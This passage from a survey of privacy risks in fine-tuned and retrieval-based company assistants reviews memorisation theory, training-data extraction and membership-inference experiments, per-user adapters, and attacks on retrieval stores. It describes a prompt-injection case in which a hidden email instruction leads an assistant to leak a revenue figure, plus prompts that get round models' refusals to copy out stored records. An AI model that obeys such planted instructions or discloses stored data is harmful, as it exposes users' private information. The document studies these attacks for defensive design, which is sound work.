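Whether a company needs to train on its documents depends on the task. Wutschitz and colleagues tested how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, predicted the abstracts of journal articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With 10% of each abstract as a prompt, the untuned model scored 10.9, or 9.71 when it could retrieve from the same authors' other articles. A model fine-tuned on all the articles' main texts scored 10.6. For 50 abstracts, they also fine-tuned a separate model on the documents open to the authors. On those abstracts, this fine-tuning scored 8.50 and retrieval from the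 same documents scored 8.42.

The model is old, and predicting an abstract from a related article suits retrieval well. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* that fine-tuning remains better for changing a model's style or teaching it the vocabulary of a field. That division seems reasonable, and it means a shop that only wants its assistant to find Dana's ticket doesn't need to train on the ticket.

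### When accurate learning requires memorising

If memorisation were only a side effect of careless training, better methods might remove it at no cost. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives an argument that for some data they can't. He considers a model that sorts examples into classes, and defines memorisation of example i as the difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = P(correct label for i, trained with i) − P(correct label for i, trained without i)

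Suppose the shop trains a model to route messages to departments. One customer writes that the wax on a table has given her son a rash, and staff label the message "product safety". If no other message resembles it, the model will probably label it correctly only by memorising it. Memorising it is useless if nothing like it arrives again, but helps if it is the first of a rare kind that turns up once in every 50,000 messages. The model can't tell which from one example, so it has to memorise both kinds to do well on the kind that recurs.

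Feldman proves that each one-off example a learner fails to fit adds τ to its expected error, where τ is the expected share of future cases that belong to the same kind, given that the kind appeared once in training. In Feldman's example there are 50,000 kinds and n = 50,000 training examples, and the kinds follow a Zipf distribution, in which the tenth most common is a tenth as common as the first. Then τ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are one-offs, so a learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's. If no kinds have a frequency near 1/n, the added error is negligible.

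This argument concerns labels, and a label such as "product safety" is not a secret. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extend it to whole examples, including their irrelevant details. Their tasks include a simplified form of predicting the next symbol in a text. A learner with only one example of a kind can't distinguish typical details from accidental ones, so a nearly optimal model has to encode almost everything about many of its one-off examples. The proof assumes that the kinds are independent of one another, a large simplification for language. It shows that the information is in the model, but not that an attacker could extract it. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear whether such settings resemble typical datasets.

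A model needs to memorise less about its examples when it has more of the same kind. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, study a learner that has to recognise a cluster of points with d coordinates from n examples. In one version of the problem, the excess information that an accurate model must hold about its examples shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. In another, each extra example cuts it by about three quarters.

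The theory gives no reason for the shop's model to memorise Dana's phone number. Thousands of customers complain about late deliveries, and the model can learn to answer them from what those complaints have in common. Removing phone numbers before training would probably not make its answers worse. If they are left in, the model may memorise them, because ordinary training optimises it to predict every token, useful or not.

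The argument applies much better to personalisation. An assistant that should remember that Dana wants calls after six has one example of that fact, and the fact is useful because it is about her. Something has to store it, but the theorems don't require that to be a neural network's weights. Brown and colleagues mention that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which answers by finding the most similar training examples, has a copy of the dataset as its "model". Retrieval works in much the same way. It stores an exact copy of Dana's message where a filter can keep it from Marcus.

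### When retrieval loses its guarantee

The guarantee for retrieval assumes that the system uses only D_v on every path to the data. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service in which AI agents belonged to separate groups. An agent whose trust level was too low to read another group's records could still fetch one by giving its identifier, because that path did not enforce the trust requirement. The operators fixed the gap the next day, and 36 repeat attempts all failed.

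Sharing infrastructure between customers can leak information even when nobody receives a forbidden document. Many services cache the results of processing a prompt's opening words. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of the security of systems that connect models to outside tools and data, warns that a shared cache can reveal whether someone else's earlier query began the same way. Services that run a trained model can have the same flaw. The remedies are to give each customer a separate cache and a separate index or filter.

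Software can also fail to apply a correct rule. In early 2026 Microsoft's Copilot Chat used emails marked confidential in its answers, although customers had set a policy to prevent it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let the assistant pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Those folders normally belong to the person asking, so the error probably didn't let users read each other's mail, but a similar mistake in a permission filter would.

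Permission lists may be wrong, which affects both methods. If the shop accidentally makes Dana's ticket public, retrieval will show it to Marcus, and software like Copilot Tuning will accept it as training data. Once the shop corrects the list, the next retrieval is safe, but a model trained on the ticket needs retraining.

Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which every permission list is correct. Bob emails Alice asking to meet and hides an instruction in the email for her assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it searches her mailbox, which she is entitled to read, finds the figure of $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd and sends the reply, which reveals the figure to Bob.

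The flaw is that the system checked only Alice's permissions, although Bob would also read the answer. In the notation above, it should use only documents in both D_Alice and D_Bob. Bhatt and colleagues therefore want the software to check the permissions of everyone who will receive the output, and to ask for Alice's explicit consent before using any other document. This would stop the attack even if the assistant obeyed the hidden instruction, because the revenue figure would never enter its input. It would also make the assistant less helpful for mail to outsiders, who can read almost nothing in Alice's mailbox, and it would not protect against false information in documents that everyone may read.

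### Separate adapters

A developer can train on users' data and keep the guarantee by never mixing the data, for example by training a separate adapter for each user. The answer is then g(θ(D_v), x), which again depends on no one else's records. The system checks permissions by choosing which adapter to load, so it has to load the right one.

Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, built such a system at Microsoft AI. It has a frozen base model, four shared adapters trained on general material about subjects such as code and security, and a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes for each user, which holds a small personal adapter and some settings. Deleting the folder removes the user's influence without retraining. In tests with four invented users, the system without a user's folder matched a never-personalised baseline in 82 to 89% of comparisons. They attribute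 the rest to random variation in the text, which is plausible because both used the same weights. The assurance that deletion works comes from the design more than from these tests, and it would be lost if anyone trained the shared adapters on users' conversations.

At 5 megabytes each, a million users' folders would take 5 terabytes, which is not much storage. It would be harder to train each adapter and to replace all of them whenever the base model changes, which would require the company to keep the users' training data or collect it again. Each adapter also learns from only one person's data, and Salemi and Zamani thought this was much of the reason their per-user adapters helped so little.

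Training one model for each group of people with the same permissions gives each model more data, but it can require too many models. Tiwari and colleagues note that m separately controlled sets of documents allow up to 2^m different permissions, which for 20 sets is over a million models. They instead train one module for each set and combine only the modules that the current user may use. The part that chooses between modules must not learn from everyone's data, since its choices could reveal something about the sets a user can't read. On text, their design improved perplexity by 38% over a model trained only on public data and added at most 1.9% to the running time.

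Some designs use fewer resources but give up part of the isolation. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) proposes replacing each personal adapter with a code of eight numbers that adjusts shared components, and acknowledges that those components still need access controls. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, give an organisation's model one adapter that reveals private details and another that masks them, and use a secret key in the prompt to select between them. In their tests the software always chose the right adapter. But the key controls only which adapter is used, and the revealing adapter was trained on all the private data. If the shop gave Marcus a key so that he could ask about his own order, he would be querying weights also trained on Dana's ticket.

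## Experiments on recovering fine-tuning data from a model

If the furniture shop fine-tunes a shared model on Dana's message, no permission check stops Marcus from getting her number. To test whether such attacks work, researchers fine-tune models on known data and then try to extract it. They have recovered phone numbers, email addresses and long passages of text this way. Success rates range from almost zero to over 90%, largely because the experiments differ in how much the attacker knows and in whether the model was trained to predict the secret.

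### How an extraction experiment works

The researchers start with secrets whose exact text they know. Some invent the secrets and plant them in the training data, while others pick them from real records, often the Enron corpus, a large set of emails that US regulators released while investigating the energy company. They fine-tune a model on data that includes the secrets, then prompt it with the words that came just before one of them. For Dana, the prompt would be "This is Dana Whitlow. The bookcase hasn't come. Please ring me on". This is a true-prefix attack, and it succeeds if the model continues with 555-0142.

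Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, give a formal version. A secret s of N tokens is extractable with prefix c if

s = the sequence s′ of N tokens with the highest P(s′ | c)

Scoring every possible sequence would take too long, so researchers usually have the model output its most probable token at each step, a method called greedy decoding. Some also sample many continuations. Most count only exact matches, so a phone number with one wrong digit counts as a failure.

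Szep and colleagues found that the attack worked much better as the prefix grew from 25 to 50 tokens, and only slightly better beyond that. Fifty tokens is roughly 35 to 40 English words, so the attacker needs the exact text of two or three sentences from the original.

The last step is to run the same prompts on a model that never trained on the secrets, because models can guess. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, asked a small model for 100 Enron email addresses it had not trained on, and it got 13 right, probably because company addresses tend to follow a pattern. To reduce such guesses, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, excluded every address that followed a common template such as first.last. They also asked for the addresses of 100 invented people. A model that gives an address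 for one of them is making up plausible addresses.

### How confidence gives training data away

Training lowers a model's loss on the text it trains on. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The simplest membership attack measures the loss on a record and guesses that the model trained on it if the loss is low. If training raises the probability of each digit of Dana's number from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss per digit falls from 2.3 to 0.9, while the loss per digit on a number that wasn't in the data stays near 2.3.

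Some text has a low loss anyway. "Thank you for your help" is easy to predict whether or not a customer wrote it to the shop. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, therefore also tested a score that subtracts the loss of the model from before fine-tuning:

score(x) = loss of x under the fine-tuned model − loss of x under the original model

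A strongly negative score means that fine-tuning made x easier to predict. On a dataset of short factual sentences, the plain loss identified an adapter's training examples with an AUC of 0.85, while the corrected score reached only 0.67. Part of the 0.85 probably came from differences between the training and test sentences that existed before fine-tuning.

An attacker can detect that a record was in the training data without being able to extract it. If training raised the probability of each digit in a seven-digit number from 0.1 to 0.2, the change would be easy to see in the loss, but the model would still produce the whole number only about once in 78,000 tries.

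### Phone numbers in fine-tuned models

The experiment closest to Dana's case is in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, by Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025). They fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on 14,500 ordinary Enron emails mixed with 2,000 target emails that contained phone numbers. Of the target emails, 1,000 appeared once in the data, and 250 each appeared two, three, four and five times. They trained LoRA adapters with three passes through the data, so even a phone number that appeared once was used in training three times.

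They then gave each model the email's text up to the phone number, let it continue by greedy decoding, and counted a success only if every digit was right.

| Copies of the email in the data | Training steps on it | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| 2 | 6 | 37.6% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 9 | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 12 | 65.2% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 15 | 73.6% | 94.4% |

The dip in the Llama column at four copies is about what chance would produce with 250 emails per group.

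These rates are alarming because three passes with an adapter is an ordinary way to fine-tune a model. The repetition is realistic too, since customers often write to a support desk several times about the same problem and sign each message with the same number. The assumption about what the attacker knows is less realistic. Someone who has the whole email up to the phone number probably received or stole it, and may well have the number already. Marcus would have to guess Dana's wording. He might get close, since complaints about late furniture resemble one another, but this experiment doesn't test approximate prefixes.

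Al Sahili and colleagues also report no rates for the two models before fine-tuning, so their experiment lacks the control. The Enron emails have been public for about two decades, and both models' earlier training may have included some of the phone numbers. But earlier training can't easily explain the whole result, because the success rate more than doubled as the number of copies in the fine-tuning data increased. Lucky guessing can't explain the result either, because a model that had learned the office's area code and exchange would still guess the last four digits correctly only once in 10,000 tries.

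The model's confidence can help an attacker judge whether an extracted number is right. Ranking the extracted numbers by the probability the model gave them separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.906 for Llama and 0.913 for Qwen. A classifier given only the words, without the model, scored 0.642. More elaborate scores gave no consistent improvement. An attacker who sees token probabilities could therefore collect a thousand numbers, a third of them right, and pick out most of the right ones.

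Greedy decoding gives the attacker only one try. *PII-Scope* (2024), an earlier study of extraction attacks on the same emails, found that repeated queries raised success rates up to fourfold. It also found phone numbers harder to extract than email addresses, which a model can partly work out from the person's name.

### Secrets that appear only in the question

Szep and colleagues found much lower recovery rates with real hospital records. They fine-tuned models on German records, including 26,306 discharge summaries, for tasks such as writing a follow-up plan. Patients' names appeared in the input but not in the text the models learned to produce. The researchers trained small adapters for 10 to 25 passes over the data, far more than the three in the phone-number experiment.

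With a 50-token prefix and greedy decoding, Llama-3.2-1B produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after it. When the attacker also supplied the first letter of the name, the number of correct answers rose from 25 to 91, but the number of distinct names was 15 both times. Without the comparison to the untuned model, all 91 correct answers could be mistaken for leaks of the fine-tuning data. The number of correct answers after fine-tuning also varied a great deal between training runs, with an average of about 46. The attacker recovered more names from larger models even without fine-tuning, and for models with 8 to 12 billion weights, fine-tuning did not consistently raise the count.

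Fine-tuning still made the models clearly more confident about the names in the records, which could help with membership inference even where extraction fails.

The two experiments most likely got different results because their models had to predict different things. Al Sahili and colleagues trained on whole emails, including phone numbers, while the hospital models only had to produce an output that left out the names. Szep and colleagues also found that repetition explained less than a quarter of the variation in which names were extracted. Names in document headers were among the most frequent in the data, but they became extractable only at a learning rate about ten times higher. Dana is therefore much safer if the shop trains only on its staff's replies and those replies don't repeat her number.

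### Full fine-tuning, adapters and trained prompts

In all the 2025 studies, adapters memorised less than full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Hou and colleagues compared six methods on the same Wikipedia text, with five passes each. The table gives the AUC of the plain loss attack.

| Method | What training changes | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | Llama 3 (1 billion) | Llama 2 (7 billion) |
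|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Head tuning | The final output layer | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA | An adapter on some attention weights | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Prefix tuning | Vectors added inside each attention layer | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Prompt tuning | Vectors added to the input | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| P-tuning | Input vectors produced by a small extra network | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

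In the last three methods, the developer freezes the model and trains a few vectors that act like extra words in the prompt. Hou and colleagues attribute the low scores to these vectors redirecting the model's attention without changing its weights. Prompt tuning used eight such vectors, which leaves little room to store anything about 22,000 pieces of text. Models trained with prompt tuning and P-tuning also predicted new Wikipedia text slightly better than those trained with LoRA, so better privacy didn't worsen predictions on this task. However, an AUC is an average over records, so a score near 0.5 doesn't rule out that a few unusual records could be identified as training data.

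Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, measured copying of training text instead of membership. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers published after GPT-2 was built, had each model write 1,000 passages without showing it any training text, and checked the passages with a plagiarism detector. With 20 copies of each paper in the data, the detector classed over half the passages from a fully fine-tuned model as paraphrases of training text. The share stayed near zero for models fine-tuned with LoRA, at every level of duplication and every model size.

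That seems to contradict the phone-number experiment, which also used LoRA, but the two attacks prompt the model differently. Wang and Li's attacker knows nothing about the training data and reads whatever the model generates, while the phone-number attacker supplies the opening words. An adapter can show no leakage on the first test and still reveal a third of its phone numbers on the second. Adapters do seem to help against informed attackers as well. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, a workshop paper, studies several parties training one model without pooling their data. LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten in that setting, even though the attackers prompted the model with the start of a training sentence.

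The protection depends on how the developer sets up the adapter. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2025), in *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested three models on two datasets and found adapter methods safer than standard fine-tuning, though some design choices unexpectedly increased memorisation. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) examines such choices within LoRA. In a transformer's attention layers, the query and key weights determine which earlier words the model draws on, and the value and output weights determine what it takes from them. Adapting the value and output weights led to more memorisation than adapting the query and key weights. A higher rank, meaning a bigger adapter, also increased memorisation, but the effect levelled off.

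Hou and colleagues adapted only the query and key weights, the safer pair. Al Sahili and colleagues adapted those plus the value weights, the output weights and three other sets, and used a learning rate four times higher. These differences probably explain much of why LoRA on a model with a billion weights looked harmless in the first experiment and leaked a third of the phone numbers in the second. The rise from 0.49 to 0.79 in the table suggests that more training passes and bigger models also weaken LoRA's protection. A company can't assume that using LoRA makes its fine-tuned model safe.

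### Later training can expose older secrets

A test run right after fine-tuning may miss secrets that become easier to extract later. Li and colleagues first trained models on email addresses from the Enron corpus, then trained them further on Wikipedia text, after which the models gave up fewer addresses. Their attacker gets only this later model and has no real addresses to work with. The attack has three steps:

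1. Ask the model for people's addresses and collect several answers for each.
2. Keep the 50 answers to which the model gives the highest probability, whether or not they are correct.
3. Train a new adapter on those 50 answers.

On GPT-2 Medium, the number of correct addresses rose from 42 to 63 out of 100. Across six models with up to about four billion weights, the gain was 6 to 21 addresses. Training on 50 random answers from the same collection raised GPT-2 Medium's number to 53, so most of the gain doesn't depend on choosing the answers well. The adapter seems to teach the model to answer this type of question using what it learned earlier.

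Li and colleagues tested that explanation in two ways. They repeated the attack using only people who appeared nowhere in the earlier training data, and recovery still rose to 57. They also loaded the successful adapters into a matching model that had never trained on the 100 addresses. That model got 13 right both with and without the adapters. If those 13 are guesses, the attack raised the number of remembered addresses from about 29 to about 50.

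The attack has limits that matter for Dana. It was much weaker when the secrets had no connection to the names, as with phone numbers. It also had almost no effect on models from which the researchers had removed the addresses by unlearning. The attacker must also be able to train the model and see its probabilities, which in practice means having the weights.

Later training can expose a model's earlier training data even when it isn't an attack. In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on emails written by another model, a common way to avoid using real data. The fine-tuned models became more likely to output real addresses from their original training data. The paper gives the increase as over 20% in its abstract and over 50% in its introduction, so the size of the effect is unclear.

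Zhang and Mireshghallah trained three models on 1,052 factual questions unrelated to email, such as a little-known person's date of birth. They rewarded correct answers using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Before and after training, they asked for 200 Enron email addresses that the models could not have worked out from the names. They also asked the models to list the Enron addresses they knew.

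| Model | Weights | Correct addresses out of 200, before → after | Real addresses listed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1 → 10 | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 10 → 27 | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 31 → 74 | 50 → 83 |

The models produced none of the addresses of the 100 invented people. About 82% of the addresses DeepSeek listed were real both before and after training, and it refused requests exactly as often. So the models had become better at retrieving what they knew, but not more likely to make up addresses or, in DeepSeek's case, less likely to refuse. The reported figures come from the point in training when recovery was highest, so they somewhat overstate the effect. The result also covers only one type of data from one company, which the models had learned in their original training rather than from fine-tuning on users' records.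 Records learned in fine-tuning would probably behave similarly, but this experiment did not show that.

A company that tests its model for leaks and finds none would have to test again after every update, even one that contains no personal data. Updates can be very frequent when a model is trained from live use.

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) turns the same effect into a membership test. The attacker rewards a model for reconstructing text, and the model improves more on text it has trained on. On planted mathematics competition problems, the test reached an AUC of 0.859, 7.6 points better than a strong loss-based method. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined why the test works by comparing what they could decode from a model's internal layers with what the model expressed in its output. Ordinary fine-tuning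 increased both for training examples. The reward-based test barely changed what they could decode. It made the model worse at expressing the target text, but less so for text it had trained on, leaving a gap of about 0.2 in log-probability per token between the two.

### Whether training on rewards leaves text behind

Reward training can clearly expose secrets that a model has already memorized, but it is less clear whether the model memorizes new ones during this training. The user's message is only the prompt for the rewarded answer, so the objective doesn't directly train the model to learn the message unless the answer repeats it.

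Several studies fit this expectation. Dai and colleagues mixed test problems into reward training in which a program checked only the model's answers and did not use the written solutions. The model's behaviour on those problems changed, but loss-based membership tests did no better than before. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise finds that how well a model fits a fixed text is a poor guide to whether it trained on a question. Its method instead compares a model's rewards and way of answering with those of a reference model. In Google's experiment, preference tuning also left little trace of hidden random strings.

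Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, extracted training questions from a reward-trained model. They used Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model with seven billion weights whose developers published its training data. They gave the model only the opening of its chat template, the special markers that show where each person's turn begins, and generated 100,000 continuations. The model wrote a question, its reasoning and an answer, and some of the questions were word-for-word copies from the reward-training data. Many of the training questions were more probable after reward training than in the base model. In some cases the probability rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, enough to expect the question about once in 100,000 tries. They call this increase counterintuitive and offer no mechanism for it.

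The two sets of results may be compatible, because they concern different text. The written solutions that Dai and colleagues left out of the reward were never part of the training, while the questions that Barbero and colleagues recovered were in the model's input at every step. Those questions were also public mathematics problems, and the base model may have seen many of them, or close variants, before. If so, reward training could have made existing knowledge easier to extract, as it did with the Enron addresses. A private message that appears nowhere else would be a better test. None of these studies trained on real users' ratings.

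The same attack worked on data from ordinary fine-tuning. Barbero and colleagues sampled OLMo 2, an open model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples, and compared its output with the training set using embeddings. Exact or nearly exact matches were rare, but the embedding comparison found at least ten times as many close matches. In one, the model reproduced a multiple-choice question with different incorrect answers. A close match with different digits doesn't expose Dana's phone number, but a close match to a customer's complaint could still reveal an illness or a divorce.

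Unlike a true-prefix attack, this one requires no knowledge of the training text, and the model outputs the user's side of the conversation. But the attacker has to control the template, which someone running an open model can do. Providers of closed models add the markers themselves, so an attacker would have to imitate those markers.

### Commercial models

Most of the experiments so far used open models with a few billion weights or fewer. Larger models usually memorise more of their original training data. Al Sahili and colleagues prompted models with 50-token prefixes from a benchmark and recovered the next 50 tokens of 19.8% of the passages from a model with 125 million weights, and of 70.6% from a model with six billion. The benchmark's designers had chosen passages that are fairly easy to extract, however. The hospital experiments suggest that this trend may not hold for fine-tuning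 data.

The best evidence on large commercial models concerns books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through the companies' own interfaces, and DeepSeek-V3.1 through another service. They trained each model on one set of books to expand a plot summary into a full passage, then gave it summaries, but no passages, of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They sampled 100 answers for each summary and measured what share of each book's words the answers reproduced in runs of at least five words, excluding phrases already in the prompt.

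Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% of a book on average and never copied more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90% of some books, and the longest copied run exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Out-of-copyright novels by Virginia Woolf worked about as well, but machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text from the original training data restores access to the rest of it.

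The headline coverage makes the copying sound more complete than it usually was. When Liu and colleagues tested on authors outside the fine-tuning data, average coverage was 49%, and about three quarters of the covered words came from runs of five to nine words. But GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, which shared phrasing can't explain. Meta published both a base and a chat version of Llama-3.1-405B. The base model reproduced the books readily, while the chat version hardly did. Fine-tuning on Murakami brought most of the text back, so the chat training had hidden the text without removing it.

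Earlier attacks on commercial models, which Liu and colleagues summarise, used fine-tuning to turn a chat model back into a plain text predictor, or used prompts designed to get round its refusals. The attackers then had the model continue a known text. These attacks make it hard to believe that a provider's refusals and filters can protect whatever the model's weights contain. They don't show that the weights contain a given user's chats, because a famous novel may appear in the original training data many times, in full and in quotation, while Dana's message would appear once.

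Attackers can also extract short secrets. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports credentials recovered from three real-world models that the researchers could only query. In its main tests, on open models with seven or eight billion weights, the method recovered an average of 35 to 49 real secrets per model, 12 to 25% more than the best method that queried the model directly. An API key is as arbitrary as a phone number, so these results are closer to Dana's case than the novels are. However, the keys were probably in code that developers collected for the models' original training, not in users' messages.

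## Experiments that attack retrieval and fine-tuning side by side

A company choosing between fine-tuning and retrieval needs to know how much each would leak from the same data, but researchers have mostly attacked one design or the other. *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. Fu, Ni and colleagues found retrieval somewhat safer, but their averages overstate the margin, and attacks designed for retrieval recover far more than the ones they used.

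### The same model with an adapter and with a store

Fu and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023. For one, they trained a LoRA adapter on question-and-answer data and stopped when results on held-out data no longer improved. For the other, they left the weights alone and gave the model the five stored passages closest to each question. They ran the same seven membership inference attacks on both, assuming an attacker who can see the model's probabilities but not its weights.

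The table gives the AUC of each attack on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting Wikipedia text.

| Attack | What it measures | Fine-tuned | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | The model's loss on the text | 0.763 | 0.599 |
| Recall | How confidence in the text shifts when other text comes first | 0.753 | 0.386 |
| Zlib | Loss, adjusted for how well the text compresses | 0.719 | 0.686 |
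| Min-K | Only the tokens the model found least likely | 0.692 | 0.690 |
| Min-K++ | The same tokens, with rescaled scores | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| LiRA | Output compared with that of a model trained on other data | 0.452 | 0.377 |
| SPV-MIA | Confidence compared with a reference built from the model's own output | 0.550 | 0.491 |

The attacks had an average AUC of 0.673 against the fine-tuned adapter and 0.571 against the retrieval store, and succeeded 67% and 59% of the time, respectively. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outside texts, they caught 8.3% of the training texts and 4.7% of the stored ones, compared with 1% for random guessing.

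The average makes retrieval look safer than it was because it includes two scores well below 0.5. An AUC of 0.386 means the attack tends to rank texts in the wrong order. An attacker who tried it on a few documents known to be in the store would notice this and reverse the ranking, raising the AUC to 0.614. Reversing the ranking for every score below 0.5 in both columns gives averages of about 0.69 for fine-tuning and 0.64 for retrieval, a gap less than half the published one.

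The strongest attack, Min-K++, scored 0.780 on both systems. An adapter and a stored passage are unlikely to change a model's probabilities by the same amount, so part of that score probably comes from something the two systems share. Llama 2 had almost certainly been trained on Wikipedia already, and some of the texts may have been easier for it to predict before Fu and colleagues added anything. They don't report scores for the unmodified model, which would have shown whether this was the case. Private messages that appear nowhere else would be a fairer test of both designs.

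On SQuAD, another set of questions about Wikipedia articles, five of the seven attacks did no better than guessing against the adapter. LiRA scored 0.84 against the adapter and 0.61 against the store, the study's clearest sign that fine-tuning left a trace of its own. This evidence is weak, though, because LiRA scored below 0.5 on TriviaQA.

Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned mildly, with a small adapter and early stopping. Hou and colleagues got an AUC of at least 0.99 from the plain loss attack after full fine-tuning, so a company that trains harder than Fu and colleagues did should expect a wider gap.

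### Membership attacks designed for retrieval

All seven attacks rely on the traces that training leaves in a model's probabilities. A retrieval system puts the document itself into the model's input, so an attacker can ask questions about it instead. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack based on such questions.

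Their attacker has a copy of a document and wants to know whether the store has one too. A language model writes a short summary, which helps the search find the document, and 30 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without it. For a paper on a sensor for spherical robots, one question asks whether such robots characteristically have a sealed outer shell. A second model answers the questions from the attacker's copy. The attacker then asks the retrieval system the same questions and computes

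score = (matching answers − λ × "I don't know" answers) / 30

where λ is the penalty for each "I don't know". Naseh and colleagues penalise these answers because a system that has the document should rarely give them.

They tested the attack on three collections of scientific and medical documents, using 1,000 documents from the store and 1,000 from outside it for each collection. Across four models, the AUC ranged from 0.927 to 0.995. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the attack caught 26 to 91% of the stored documents. Fu and colleagues used different data and an older model, so their 4.7% isn't directly comparable. Still, differences in data alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. This attacker also has less access, seeing only the text of the answers.

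The attack cost under two cents per document at January 2025 prices. It was also hard to notice, because a GPT-4o classifier flagged only 1.2% of its queries, compared with 63 to 100% of those from earlier attacks on retrieval, which often asked the system outright what was in its input.

The attack needs a long and specific document, so it would work poorly on Dana's three-sentence message and much better on a hospital's discharge letter. It gave false alarms when the model already knew the answers or the store held a similar document. The attacker must also be able to retrieve the document, which a permission filter would prevent.

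Whether retrieval is safer against membership inference therefore depends on who can search the store. If every user can search everything, retrieval may well be worse than a lightly trained adapter.

### Copying documents out of the store

Extraction does more damage than membership inference, and the attacker doesn't need to have the document already. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Good and The Bad* that extraction was easy with the models of the time. They built one retrieval store from about 500,000 Enron emails and another from 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. Their attacker sent 250 questions, each with a request to repeat the retrieved text. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 116 of the 250 questions made the system copy at least 20 tokens in a row from an email. When the attacker asked about particular diseases, 183 of 250 questions produced text copied from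 the medical conversations.

Companies have since trained their models to refuse some of these requests, and application developers can add their own instructions. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested whether these defenses are enough. They put 1,000 medical conversations in a store and told each model to refuse to disclose stored text. The system retrieved ten conversations per question, so an attacker would need at least 100 questions to see the whole store. They counted a conversation as extracted only if the output was nearly identical to it.

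| Model | After 100 questions | After 300 questions | Best earlier attack, after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.7% | 48.1% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.8% | 45.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 49.4% | 17.8% |

The instructions stopped most of the earlier attacks, but not a new one that adapted its wording to each model. When He and colleagues ran the new attack on the same models without retrieval, it recovered nothing, so the text it recovered with retrieval must have come from the store. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may refuse more often. But these models also seemed safe until someone wrote a better attack, which is a reason not to rely on refusals.

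The percentages depend on the size of the store. An attacker who receives ten documents per question can see at most 3,000 documents in 300 questions, which is 0.6% of a store of 500,000. The risk to any one customer is much lower in a store that large, although the attacker can keep asking questions or aim them at a particular person.

In *RAG-CT*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four published attacks, each with 100 questions, against stores that had no defences. On medical conversations, 69 to 93% of the questions extracted at least one personal detail, such as a name, phone number or date of birth, and on emails every question did. The most productive attack collected 201 personal details from the email store.

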